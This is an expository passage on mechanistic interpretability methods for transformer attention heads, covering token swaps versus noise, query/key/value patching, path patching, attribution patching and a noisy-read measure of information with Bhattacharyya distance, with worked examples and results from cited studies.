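Some researchers keep only the pairs on which the model answers correctly, or on which the swap changes its answer. That makes sense when looking for the heads behind a behaviour, but when testing which tokens a head's projections can distinguish, it would discard swaps that affect the head but not the output. Where possible, each pair should also be run in both directions, with "stranger" as the original in one run and "visitor" in the other, as Zhang and Nanda did with their 145 pairs of factual prompts.

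### Why use a real token instead of noise or zeros

Another way to remove a word's information is to add random noise to its embedding, which requires no matching replacement word. Researchers once used this method widely to find where models store facts. Zhang and Nanda compared it with token replacement in GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence. They either replaced the second "John" with "Mary" or added noise with three times the spread of the embeddings.

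On the original sentences, the name-copying heads gave "Mary" an average attention weight of 0.58. After the replacement, they showed the same pattern with the names' roles swapped. After the noise, they attended almost equally to the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda restored the values of the heads that steer the name-copying heads. With the replacement, this fully recovered the model's original preference for "Mary" (1.04, where 1 is complete recovery), but with noise it recovered only 0.49.

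Noise also gave a misleading result for L0H10, which appeared to harm the model's performance. Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by attending from the second "John" to the first and signalling that the name is repeated. Under noise, its attention to the first "John" largely disappeared, probably because the noise goes directly into the embedding that this first-layer head reads.

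Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states it never met in training, so its parts stop working as they normally do. They call their evidence tentative. The two methods do not always disagree so sharply. On the prompts about years, each method found five heads that helped GPT-2 small, by one common measure, and three of these heads were the same. Noise also does not always exaggerate effects. In a larger GPT-2 model, noise made the layers that seemed to store facts stand out two to five times more than replacement did, but replacement gave the sharper result in some arithmetic tasks in the language model GPT-J.

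Later work mostly favors replacement. Heimersheim and Nanda report that few researchers still use noise, partly because its strength is hard to set, and the model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly too weak. They also have doubts about setting a component's output to zero, since zero has no special meaning inside a network, and consider the component's average output a slightly better substitute. *reward-lens* describes zeroing as outside the model's normal range by construction.

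Another reason to swap tokens is that noise and zeros remove everything about a word at once. A response then shows only that the head uses something about the word, not whether it can tell "stranger" from "visitor". Murphy's method instead uses noise to set how precisely a model fine-tuned to cope with noise can read its own state, and the difference between the two texts still comes from a real token.

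### Swaps in protein models

Proteins are a useful test case because biologists have a standard measure of how similar two tokens are. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, and protein language models treat each amino acid as a token. The measure is a table called BLOSUM62, which scores how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution.

Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied ESM-3 and ESM-C, two models trained to fill in hidden amino acids. They used proteins in which a segment occurs twice, hid one amino acid in one copy, and looked for the components that recover it from the other copy. To create the altered sequence, they replaced every amino acid in the other copy with its most similar substitute in BLOSUM62. They also tried using the least similar substitutes, shuffling the segment, and replacing its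 amino acids with a mask token.

The control applied the same change to a segment on the opposite side of the hidden amino acid, at the same distance. Every kind of change to the repeated copy harmed ESM-3's predictions much more than the control did. The effects were strongest in artificial proteins, where the repeat was the only clue, and weaker in natural ones.

Replacing amino acids with similar ones gave the smallest set of important components, and the other methods found mostly the same components plus some extras. This is probably because a similar substitute keeps much of the original's chemistry, so components that respond only to the chemistry barely change. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the choice of swap affects the size of the set more than the mechanism it reveals. This conclusion holds less well for individual neurons in the feed-forward layers, where shuffling recovered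 83% of the neurons found with similar substitutes, but only 73.5% of those tied to BLOSUM62 or other biological groupings.

In ESM-3, 149 of 1,152 attention heads were important in at least four of five repeated searches, each with 500 pairs. Another 31 heads turned up at least once but did not recur often enough, which shows how much the result can vary even with 500 pairs. To sort the 149 heads, the researchers measured several properties of each and grouped heads with similar profiles. One property was how much a head's attention changed between the original and altered proteins:

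$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_{ij}\,\log\frac{A_{ij}}{A'_{ij}}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$ in the original protein, $A'_{ij}$ is the same weight in the altered protein, and $N$ is the number of positions. The result is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the weights don't change. If a head's weights on two positions change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.6, the divergence is 0.33 with natural logarithms.

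| Kind of head in ESM-3 | Number | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-offset: attends a set distance away | 99 | 0.080 |
| Amino-acid-biased: prefers certain amino acids | 43 | 0.283 |
| Induction: attends to the matching place in the other copy | 7 | 0.761 |

The order fits the predictions for GPT-2, with fixed-offset heads in place of previous-token heads. But the divergence was one of the properties used to form the groups, so the gaps between them partly result from the grouping itself. The divergence also doesn't show whether a head's query or its key caused the change, and it doesn't measure changes in the value.

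Pomerants and colleagues also changed one copy gradually. The induction heads' contribution fell sharply once 30–40% of a 10-amino-acid copy had changed, but with 30 amino acids it held until 75–80% had changed. A single swap in a long repeated passage may therefore leave an induction head's behaviour almost unchanged, because the rest of the passage still matches.

### Add controls

The simplest control is to run the same text twice, which should show no difference. A second is to swap a word that should not matter to the head. For a head that supposedly reads only the previous token, the key at "suddenly" should respond to a change in "stranger" but hardly to a change in the word before "stranger". It also helps to include one drastic replacement, such as "quickly", because a test that finds no response even to that may not be sensitive enough to find anything.

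Where the text has a right answer, another control is a swap that leaves the answer unchanged. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) uses this control in testing whether heads carry a particular operation, such as addition. Quirke moves a head's output from one prompt to another that needs a different operation, and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. For the control, the two prompts need different operations but have the same answer, such as an addition and a multiplication that both come to 9. If this swap changes the model's scores about as much, the effect may come from the answer and not the operation.

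This happened with L14H15, an attention head in the openly available language model Qwen. Part of the head's output carries information about comparisons such as "largest" and "smallest". Adding that information to a prompt raised the log-probability of the corresponding answer by 0.222, but same-answer controls could have a similar effect.

Quirke also moved outputs between prompts that need the same operation, as a control. Moving L0H0's output from a prompt about adding hours to a clock time into one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. The same-operation control raised it by 1.338, so the first increase is not good evidence that the head carries "add". The head's output seems to carry general information about its source prompt.

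One could change "4 + 5" to "3 + 6", which keeps the answer at 9, or to "4 + 6", which makes it 10, and compare the head's responses to the two swaps. A head that tracks the answer should respond only to the second swap, while one that reads the individual numbers should respond to both.

Finally, the head needs to be compared with other heads from the same layer, because a swap's effect on the stream changes with depth. One random choice is not enough, because Xu's random controls varied widely. Quirke compared selected groups of heads with random groups. The selected groups stood out in the cases checked, but in several cases in Llama and Mistral, two other open models, some random groups also had large effects.

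Controls can also change a head's label. *The Anxiety of Influence* used them to reclassify L3H0 from a head that checks for earlier appearances of a token to a "prefix-attention" head. Cao and colleagues had identified the same head as a duplicate-token head on a single prompt.

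## Replacing the query, key and value inputs one at a time

A token swap usually changes a head's query, key and value together, often at several positions. Comparing runs on the original and swapped texts shows all these differences, but not which of them changes the head's behaviour. To find out, a researcher can use patching within that head, running the original text again and replacing one changed input at a time with the corresponding input from the swapped text.

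### Running the test

Suppose the first text contains "stranger suddenly" and, later on, "stranger" again. The second text has "visitor" in place of the first "stranger". The test takes four steps:

1. Run the model on both texts and store the head's query, key and value at every position.
2. Run the first text again, but overwrite the head's queries with the ones stored from the second text. Keep its own keys and values, and let the model compute everything after that as usual.
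3. Do the same with only the keys, and then with only the values.
4. After each run, record the attention score and weight between the two positions of interest, the head's output, and the model's prediction.

A change can stop at any of these stages. Even if it alters the softmax output, it may only move weight between two positions with similar values, leaving the head's output almost unchanged. The head's output may also change without changing the prediction, sometimes because other heads compensate.

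When measuring how a replacement affects the prediction, the difference between two logits is more informative than the answer. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, asked Qwen3-4B for an integer between 1 and 30. It answered 17, and raising one MLP neuron's activation just before the answer changed this to 15. They then copied part of the model's internal state from the unedited run into the edited one, and vice versa. Both copies shifted the log-odds of 7 against 5, as the second digit, by about 0.29. But the log-odds started at +0.39 in the unedited run and −0.03 in the edited run, so only the copy into the edited run changed the answer. Counting changed answers would have hidden that the two effects were equally large.

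Two more runs check for programming errors. Overwriting the head's inputs with the inputs stored from the same text should change nothing. Overwriting all three inputs at every position with those from the second text should reproduce the head's output on that text exactly, because the output depends on nothing else.

In an ideal induction head, replacing only the key at "suddenly" should remove most of the attention it receives from the later "stranger". Keys are best replaced one position at a time, since they may differ slightly at every position after the swap.

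### The score change has three parts

Let $q$ and $k$ be the query and key in the first text, and suppose the second text has $q + \Delta q$ and $k + \Delta k$. In GPT-2 small, the score between them changes by

$$\Delta s = \frac{\Delta q \cdot k \;+\; q \cdot \Delta k \;+\; \Delta q \cdot \Delta k}{8}$$

Replacing only the query measures the $\Delta q \cdot k$ part of the change in the attention score, and replacing only the key measures the $q \cdot \Delta k$ part. The remaining part, $\Delta q \cdot \Delta k$, appears only when both inputs change. It equals the effect of replacing both together minus the two single effects.

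The product of the query and key changes can be the largest of the three terms. In the control text "X B … X", the same new token replaces both A's. Suppose that a matching query and key have a score of $s$ and a mismatched pair has a score of 0. Changing only the query or only the key lowers the score by $s$, and the product adds $2s$. Replacing both therefore leaves the score at $s$, although replacing either one alone reduces it to 0.

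### A head small enough to check by hand

Consider the text "A B … X D … A". An idealised induction head at the last A compares its query only with the keys at B and D. We leave out the scaling factor and set the query to (2, 0). The key at B is (1, 0), which encodes that the previous token was A, and the key at D is (0, 1), which encodes that the previous token was X. The values are +1 at B and −1 at D, so a positive output favours B.

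The scores are 2 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. Replacing the first A with X changes the key at B to (0, 1), and replacing the last A with X changes the query to (0, 2). We also assume that the second text reduces the value at B to 0, so that the example includes a value change.

| Inputs taken from the second text | Scores at B and D | Weights at B and D | Output |
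|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Key at B | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| Query | 0, 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | −0.76 |
| Key and query | 2, 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| Value at B | 2, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Key, query and value | 2, 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.50 |

The key change alone lowers the output by 0.76, and the query change alone lowers it by 1.52. Together they lower it by 0.76, less than the sum of 2.28. One reason is the product term. Each change alone lowers B's score by 2, but the product term adds 4, so the score returns to 2. The other reason is softmax, which makes B's weight depend on D's score as well. D's score has risen from 0 to 2, so B's weight falls from 0.88 to 0.50 even though B's score is the same as at the start.

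The effect of the key also depends on the query. The new key lowers the output from 0.76 to 0 with the old query, but raises it from −0.76 to 0 with the new query. This is another reason to run each pair in both directions.

Replacing the value input has a simpler effect. With the attention weights fixed, the output changes by the weight times the change in the value, here 0.88 × (−1) = −0.88. If the head already has the new query, the weight is 0.12, so the same value change lowers the output by only 0.12.

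Cheng and colleagues found a similar interaction in a small trained model that had learned to look up the label that followed a repeated adjective. They retrained only the embeddings of the 16 adjectives, so that "pleasant" would also retrieve the label given to "wonderful". Accuracy on this new task rose from 36.1% to 100%. Copying only the keys from the retrained model into the original gave 50.6%, copying only the queries gave 62.0%, and copying both gave 100%. Adding the two gains would predict only 76.5%. Some of the gap between 76.5% and 100% may arise because accuracy counts only whether the right label ranks first. Copying only the values left accuracy at 36.1%, so the retraining had changed how the model found the label, not what it copied.

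### Splitting the score change in larger models

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a split of this kind to study how models detect changes to their own internal state. They showed a model ten labelled words and, in some runs, added a vector representing a concept to the residual stream at one of them. The model had to name the affected word or answer "none". Adding the vector left the text unchanged, but the algebra is the same as for a token swap.

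They analysed 32 middle-layer heads in each of three open models. These heads influence whether the model reports a change at all. With a superscript *new* for the run with the added vector, their split of the score change has two parts:

$$\Delta s = \frac{q^{\text{new}} \cdot \Delta k \;+\; \Delta q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query. Because $q^{\text{new}} = q + \Delta q$, the part labelled "key" includes the product of both changes. They split the change in the head's output in the same way, into a part from changed values, read with the new weights, and a part from changed weights, applied to the old values. They then removed one part at a time from all 32 heads and counted how often the model named the right word.

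| Model | Nothing removed | Query part removed | Key part removed | Weight part removed | Value part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 48.3% | 43.6% | 32.1% | 38.8% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.3% | 67.3% | 65.4% | 67.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.7% | 83.1% | 58.2% | 74.1% | 13.9% |

Changes in keys mattered more than changes in the query, and changes in values mattered most. The difference between key and query is less clear than it looks in the table, because the key part includes the product. In Gemma, the change in the query was about 26% of the original query's length, and Zou and colleagues warn that the product is not negligible there. Reporting the product separately would have shown how much of the 25-point drop came from the keys alone.

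The size of a score change is a poor guide to its effect on attention. Across the whole text, the query part was 0.63 to 1.63 times the size of the key part, but removing the key part changed the attention pattern three to seven times as much as removing the query part, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The query part was spread thinly over roughly 90 positions, and any amount it adds equally to all of them has no effect after softmax.

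A large change in a key can also have little effect on the attention score if the query's projection onto it is small. For concepts that the models located more easily, the main component of the key change was only 8–22% larger than for harder ones, but the query's projection onto it was 20–80% larger. The score at the relevant position changed 1.8 to 5.3 times as much.

Researchers can also bypass the query and key and set the attention weights by hand. In each model, Zou and colleagues found one or two later heads that help select which word the model names. They placed the vector at one word and forced these heads to attend to the token just after another word. Qwen then named the other word in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. Gemma still named the word with the vector in 28%, so its answer depends less on these two heads.

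Separating keys from values is harder when a test covers several layers. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of earlier positions. In the experiment with 17 and 15, both answers begin with 1, so the edit could influence the second digit only through the keys and values stored just before the answer. Huang and Liu replaced these in layers 32 and 33. Replacing the values alone produced about 54% of the edit's effect, the keys alone about 14%, and both together about 68%. But changing a value in layer 32 also changes the residual stream from which layer 33 computes its query, so Huang and Liu do not treat the two figures as separate measures of what the heads copy and where they attend. Replacing inputs in a single head and recording that head's own output avoids this problem.

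### Following one earlier head into one input

Replacing a head's key shows that the key matters, but the key draws on everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. Path patching changes only what one earlier component, the sender, contributes to one input of a later head, the receiver. It uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum:

1. Run both texts and store the sender's output from each.
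2. Take the stream that the receiver reads in the first text. Subtract the sender's output from it and add the sender's output from the second text.
3. Normalise this altered stream and compute only the receiver's key from it. Then rerun the first text with that key.

The same steps work for the query and the value. If L4H11, the previous-token head in GPT-2 small, supplies most of what L5H5's key contains about the preceding token, then changing the path from L4H11 to that key should have most of the effect of replacing the whole key. A much smaller effect would mean that L5H5 gets the information from other heads, or indirectly from L4H11 through another component.

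Wang and colleagues introduced the method for the sentence about Mary and John. The heads that copy "Mary" into the answer receive the decisive information through their query at the last word. It comes from heads in layers 7 and 8, which pass on the fact that "John" occurs twice. Working backwards in this way, they found a circuit of 26 heads.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths through a network. Consider two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add their output to the stream. If we write the input $x$ separately for each path it takes, the network computes

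$$G = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Normally all four copies are the same text. We can test the claim that $f_1$ does not use what $f_0$ writes by putting the second text into $x_3$ and leaving the first text in the other three. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same.

This reverses the logic of replacing a single input. A researcher who replaces a key that should matter expects a change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues replace everything that a hypothesis calls unimportant and expect none. They measure how far the result falls short:

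$$\text{proportion explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average change when only the unimportant paths get the other text}}{\text{average change when all the paths get it}}$$

A score of 100% means that the paths called important are enough to keep the output the same, but other paths may also contribute. For example, if a model outputs the majority answer of ten components and all ten give the same answer, any six of them are enough to determine the output, so a hypothesis that names only those six will score 100%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of whether the paths suffice, not of whether the list is complete.

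### How much the simple account of induction heads explains

In the standard account, an induction head gets its value from the token at B, its query from the current token, and its key from a previous-token head. Researchers tested these claims on an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads, using causal scrubbing, which includes path patching as a special case. The model's main previous-token head was L0H0, and its induction heads were L1H5 and L1H6.

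The researchers evaluated the model only at tokens after which induction is especially useful. Its average prediction loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the induction heads' outputs with those from an unrelated text. The two heads therefore reduce the loss by 0.053. Each hypothesis's score is how much of this reduction remains when everything irrelevant under the hypothesis comes from the unrelated text. The Q, K and V columns each show the result of restricting only that input.

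| What the hypothesis allows the induction heads to use | Q | K | V | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q and V: the token itself. K: the previous-token head | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the usual output of the layer 0 heads, but not how their attention varies with the text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also, for Q and K, the two tokens further back | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also, for Q and K, the real attention of L0H0 and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
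| As in the third row, but for Q those three heads always attend to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple account recovers only about a third of the heads' contribution. It does best on the value and worst on the query. One likely reason is that many layer 0 heads attend partly to the current token, so they write a transformed copy of it into the residual stream. The induction head's query can use this copy in addition to the original embedding, but the first hypothesis removes the copy.

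Letting the query and key depend on three tokens instead of one gave another large gain. This agrees with Adam Scherlis's finding that matching two tokens in a row explains some of an induction head's behavior.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the same claims on what appears to be the same model and got lower scores: 64.1% for the value, 48.7% for the query, 53.3% for the key and 28.2% for all three. They used all tokens in ordinary web text, not only those where induction helps. They also averaged the absolute change in loss at each token. In the causal-scrubbing test, a rise at one token can cancel a fall at another, which makes a hypothesis look better than it is.

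They then refined the hypothesis in steps. Allowing for layer 0 heads that attend to the current token raised the joint score from 28.2% to 48.6%, and allowing three tokens of context raised it to 55.2%. To find what the hypothesis still missed, they looked at individual tokens where the restricted model did worse than the original. These tokens were often words that had already appeared in the text, even where no "A B … A" pattern predicted them.

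They concluded that L1H5 does more than induction. It also raises the probability of earlier tokens simply because they have appeared, and it probably attends most to tokens that tend to recur. This requires information about which token is at B, so they allowed the head's key at B to depend on B itself, and the score rose to 73.5%. An ideal induction head's key at B would not depend on B. Swapping "suddenly" for another word and replacing only the key at that position would show whether a head has this second function.

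### Restoring a single key

Cheng and colleagues directly tested the key's role. Their models combine ordinary attention with layers that read only nearby text or keep a running memory. These layers have no comparable attention patterns, so they patched the update that a whole layer adds to the stream. They rescaled each replacement to the size of the original update so that a larger vector alone could not produce an effect. They then measured how much the logit of "Oslo" minus that of "Rome" changed in texts of the form "Anna Oslo … Ben Rome … Anna".

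Carrying tests whether the name has reached "Oslo", Matching tests how the last "Anna" finds its target, and Copying tests what it then copies. The Copying test replaces only what the attention head reads out, not a whole layer's update. The effects in the Carrying test were concentrated in the layers just before a full attention layer, and those in the Matching and Copying tests were concentrated within that attention layer.

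To connect these steps, they disrupted Carrying and then restored the attention layer's undisturbed inputs one at a time. The table shows how much the disruption reduced the margin between "Oslo" and "Rome", and how much of that loss each input recovered.

| Model | Margin lost | Restored by the key at "Oslo" | By the value at "Oslo" | By the query at the last "Anna" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer test model | 4.42 | 4.42 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
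| Hybrid with 79 million parameters | 2.71 | 2.68 | 0.06 or less | 0.00 |
| Hybrid with 318 million parameters | 2.22 | 1.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.44 | 1.42 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Replacing the key input alone restored between 83% and 100% of the loss. The figure for the 318-million-parameter hybrid is the sum of the gains from two attention layers. The value is a more informative control than the query, because the disruption changes the stream that supplies both the key and the value at "Oslo". The disruption probably had little chance to reach the query, which sits at a later position, so the zeros in the last column are weaker evidence.

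The same method can show which input causes a failure. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave a small model 16 records, 15 of which had adjectives of the same category as the target but a different answer. Accuracy fell to 20.8%. Replacing the keys of the competing records with keys from records of another category restored it to 100%, but replacing their values left it at 21.0%. Conversely, putting the conflicting keys into a text without conflicts lowered accuracy from 100% to 21.1%, while putting in the conflicting values did not lower it.

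Attention patterns alone would not always have identified the right head. In all eight combinations of model, training run and attention layer compared, one head had both the largest Matching effect and the largest Copying effect, but it was not always the head with the largest attention weight on the source. A head can attend strongly to "Oslo" and still write little that favours "Oslo" over "Rome". A search for heads should therefore include the effect of replacing their inputs and not rely on attention weight.

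A model can also perform well without using this route. A small model whose memory layer was given a strong running state still recalled the right answer in 97.7% of cases, but Carrying had no effect. The model was reading the answer from the memory layer at the last "Anna" and did not need the key at "Oslo". If a token swap fails to change a key, the model may be solving the task elsewhere.

### Estimating replacements from gradients

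Replacing one input at a time is slow on a large model. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so replacing one input of each head at each position in a 100-token text takes 120,000 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive the prediction is to each internal value. This makes it roughly 30,000 times cheaper. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are a head's query, key or value in the two texts, and $m$ is the logit difference, the estimate is

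$$\Delta m \approx (a_2 - a_1) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{first text}}$$

This approximation treats the model as linear near the first text. The head's output is linear in the value, so when only the value changes, any error comes from later layers. The query and key go through softmax, where the approximation can fail badly.

In the toy head, the true effect of the new key is −0.76, but the gradient at the original key gives an estimate of −0.42. If we start from the second text and put the old key back, the gradient estimate is a gain of 1.00, while the true gain is again 0.76. For the query, the estimate is −0.84 and the true effect is −1.52. Each estimate holds the other input fixed, so the sum of the key and query estimates omits the product term.

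The gradient estimate is worst for a head that already gives nearly all its attention to one position. A weight $A$ responds to a small change in its own score at a rate of $A(1-A)$, which is almost zero when $A$ is near 1. If the toy head's query were (10, 0) instead of (2, 0), its weight on B would be 0.99995. The gradient would then predict that the new key lowers the output by 0.0009, but the real replacement lowers it from almost 1 to 0. The heads that researchers label as previous-token or induction heads are sharp in this way. For L4H11, which gives the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined, $A(1-A)$ is only about 0.01.

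On the sentences about Mary and John in GPT-2 small, the estimates nevertheless agreed well with the measured effects of replacing head outputs, queries, keys and values. They agreed poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, probably because these change a lot at once and layer normalisation makes the effect of a large change far from linear. So the method can work on queries and keys, but one successful comparison doesn't guarantee that it will work for a different head or text.

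We can fix the softmax problem by computing the attention weights exactly from the replaced query or key and using the gradient only for the step from the weights to the prediction. In the toy head, this gives the correct −0.76 for the key, and −1.00 when the query is (10, 0). It takes little compute, because the stored queries and keys are enough to recompute the weights without another run of the whole model. It is then sensible to use the estimates only to rank heads, and to check the highest-ranked ones, along with any sharp head of interest, by replacing their inputs.

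## Measuring how much of a distinction reaches each projection

Replacing a head's key shows how the head responds to a different key, but not how much of the difference between "stranger" and "visitor" the original key contained, or whether that amount is large for a vector of 64 numbers. Measuring this requires a scale for differences between internal states. The distance between the two vectors is a poor choice because it is not a reliable guide to what a model can use.

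### Equal distances, unequal effects

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the residual stream at layer 2 of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the stream had moved at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations made little difference, and the angle at which the response became large depended on the direction. Meaningful directions, such as the average difference between sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home", had more effect than random directions at the same angle. The model's predictions were up to 70 times as sensitive to some directions as to others.

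This sensitivity can be calculated. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the stream at one position, and $p$ the predicted probabilities. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that a small push $\alpha v$ changes the predictions by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top G\, v, \qquad G = J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big) J$$

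They tested this on random directions at 14 strengths, and the predicted divergence closely matched the measured one. The eigenvalues of $G$ show how the sensitivity is spread over directions. In four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the median effective number of sensitive directions was between 23 and 47, or 0.7% to 1.2% of the stream's dimensions, and these directions changed between texts. Two token swaps can therefore move the stream equally far while only one changes the predictions.

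The matrix $G$ describes the effect on the final predictions, so it cannot show what a single head can access. Murphy's method gives a scale that applies at every read, including each head's query, key and value.

### Adding noise to the reads

Murphy blurs each read of the residual stream and trains the model to work despite the blur. If the blur hides a difference between two states, no later step can recover that difference from that read, so the size of the blur provides a unit for measuring differences.

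Write $n(x) = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ for layer normalisation without the learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$. Each read then takes four steps:

1. Normalise the stream vector: $z = n(x)$.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise of scale $\tau$ to every entry: $z + \eta$, with $\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2 I)$.
3. Normalise again: $y = n(z + \eta)$.
4. Apply the learned $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as usual, and pass the result to the heads or the MLP.

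The first step gives every state the same length, $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. Without it, the model could learn to overcome the noise by making its states larger. The third step restores that length, so two reads can differ only in direction.

GPT-2 small has 25 of these reads, two in each of its 12 layers (one before the heads and one before the MLP) and one before the final logits. At a given position, each of a layer's twelve heads computes its query, key and value from the same noisy read.

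Noise limits how much information a read can carry. Murphy measures this limit in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and bounds it by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy read's distribution and a uniform distribution over all directions. In the 767 dimensions that remain after subtracting the mean, the bound is very close to $\frac{767}{2}\ln(1 + 1/\tau^2)$. The figures below use this approximation. The cosine measures how closely the noisy read's direction matches that of the true state.

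| Noise scale $\tau$ | Average cosine with the true state | Nats per read | Total if all 25 reads have this noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.999 | 2,299 | 57,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 617 | 15,400 |
| 0.74 | 0.80 | 398 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 266 | 6,600 |
| 10.1 | 0.10 | 3.7 | 94 |

The noise need not be the same everywhere. Murphy fixes a total budget $B$ for all 25 reads and lets training choose the split through 25 learned numbers $a_t$:

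$$B_t = B\,\frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{a_s}}$$

A lookup table converts each read's share into its noise scale. The shares always add up to $B$, so a read can become more precise only if others become less precise.

Murphy then fine-tunes the split and all of the model's weights on about 2 billion tokens of web text to match the next-token probabilities of the original, noise-free GPT-2 small. The noise starts at 0.05 and rises to its target over the first 6 of 25 training epochs. Murphy also turns off dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, because it would add noise that isn't included in the budget.

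An earlier method, described in *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026), put a small noisy encoder and decoder after each of the 36 heads of a vision transformer and trained the transformer with a penalty on the information that the heads wrote to the stream. That method measures what each head sends, while the noisy reads measure what is available for a head to take in, which is the relevant quantity for a token swap. The noisy reads also need only 25 extra parameters and can start from an existing model.

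### How closely the noisy model follows GPT-2 small

A distance measured in the noisy model is informative about GPT-2 only if the two models behave alike. Murphy trained noisy versions with different total budgets and found that their predictions stayed close to GPT-2's down to roughly 10,000 nats. Below that, both the match to GPT-2 and the performance on held-out text steadily worsened. With a large enough budget, the mismatch can stay within hundredths of a nat. If 10,000 nats were split equally among the reads, each read would point about 36 degrees away from the true state, so the fine-tuned model tolerates considerable imprecision.

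Fine-tuned GPT-2 models can work without layer normalisation with little increase in loss. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, apparently a version of the study by Baroni and colleagues, reports a rise of 0.03 for GPT-2 XL.

The noisy model may work differently inside from the original GPT-2 small even when their predictions are similar, and the learned split gives a reason for caution. Most layers received fairly even shares, with attention reads generally getting less than the MLP reads in the same layer, and the final read getting the most. But at 15,000 nats, the budget Murphy used to compare heads, both reads in layer 1 and the attention read in layer 11 had fallen to the lowest rate that the lookup table allows. Their noise scale is about 10, so they carry fewer than four nats each, compared with an average of 600 per read. The noisy model therefore makes almost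 no use of layer 1, which the original model presumably uses.

This probably also explains why Murphy's comparison of key projections covers only layers 2 to 10. Almost none of the distinction reaches the heads in layers 1 and 11, and in layer 0 the keys at positions after the swapped token are still the same in both texts.

A smaller budget makes more of the model unusable for this purpose. Murphy labels each budget by the noise it would give if all reads had equal shares. At a label of 1, or about 6,600 nats, five of the 25 reads are at the floor, and at a label of 2, thirteen are. The researcher therefore has to choose a budget small enough for the noise to matter and large enough to keep the heads of interest working.

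### Overlap as a measure of difference

With noise, a state no longer gives a single reading but a cloud of possible readings. Two states are easy to distinguish if their clouds hardly overlap. The Bhattacharyya coefficient measures the overlap between two probability densities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the Bhattacharyya distance is minus its logarithm:

$$\mathrm{BC} = \int \sqrt{p_1(y)\,p_2(y)}\;dy \qquad\qquad \mathrm{BD} = -\ln \mathrm{BC}$$

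The coefficient is 1 for identical clouds (distance zero) and 0 for clouds that do not overlap at all (infinite distance). *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (Murphy and Bassett, 2022) uses the coefficient to show which input values a prediction model treats as different. In a model trained on bicycle-rental data, the clouds for weekend days and weekdays were distinguishable, while other pairs of days overlapped to varying degrees.

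The coefficient also bounds the error in guessing which state produced a reading. If the two states are equally likely, the best possible guess is wrong with probability at most $\mathrm{BC}/2$, so a coefficient of 0.1 means it is wrong at most 5% of the time. *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (Nielsen, 2014) explains and extends this standard bound.

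The calculation is simplest in flat space with Gaussian noise of scale 1. Let the two states be $a$ and $b$, with midpoint $m$ and difference $\Delta = a - b$. Multiplying the densities and taking the square root gives a Gaussian centred on $m$, times a constant:

$$\sqrt{p_1(y)\,p_2(y)} = \mathcal{N}(y;\, m, I)\; e^{-|\Delta|^2/8}$$

The Gaussian integrates to 1, so $\mathrm{BC} = e^{-|\Delta|^2/8}$ and $\mathrm{BD} = |\Delta|^2/8$. For noise of scale $\tau$, the distance is $|\Delta|^2/(8\tau^2)$.

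If a token swap changes a three-number state by $\Delta = (3, 4, 0)$, the distance at the read is $(9 + 16)/8 = 3.125$. Suppose a head's key contains only the first number, its value only the second and its query only the third. Each projection keeps the noise on the number it reads, so the same formula applies to each.

| | Difference | Distance | Retained fraction | Coefficient | Bound on wrong guesses | Actual wrong guesses |
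|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole read | (3, 4, 0) | 3.125 | 100% | 0.04 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
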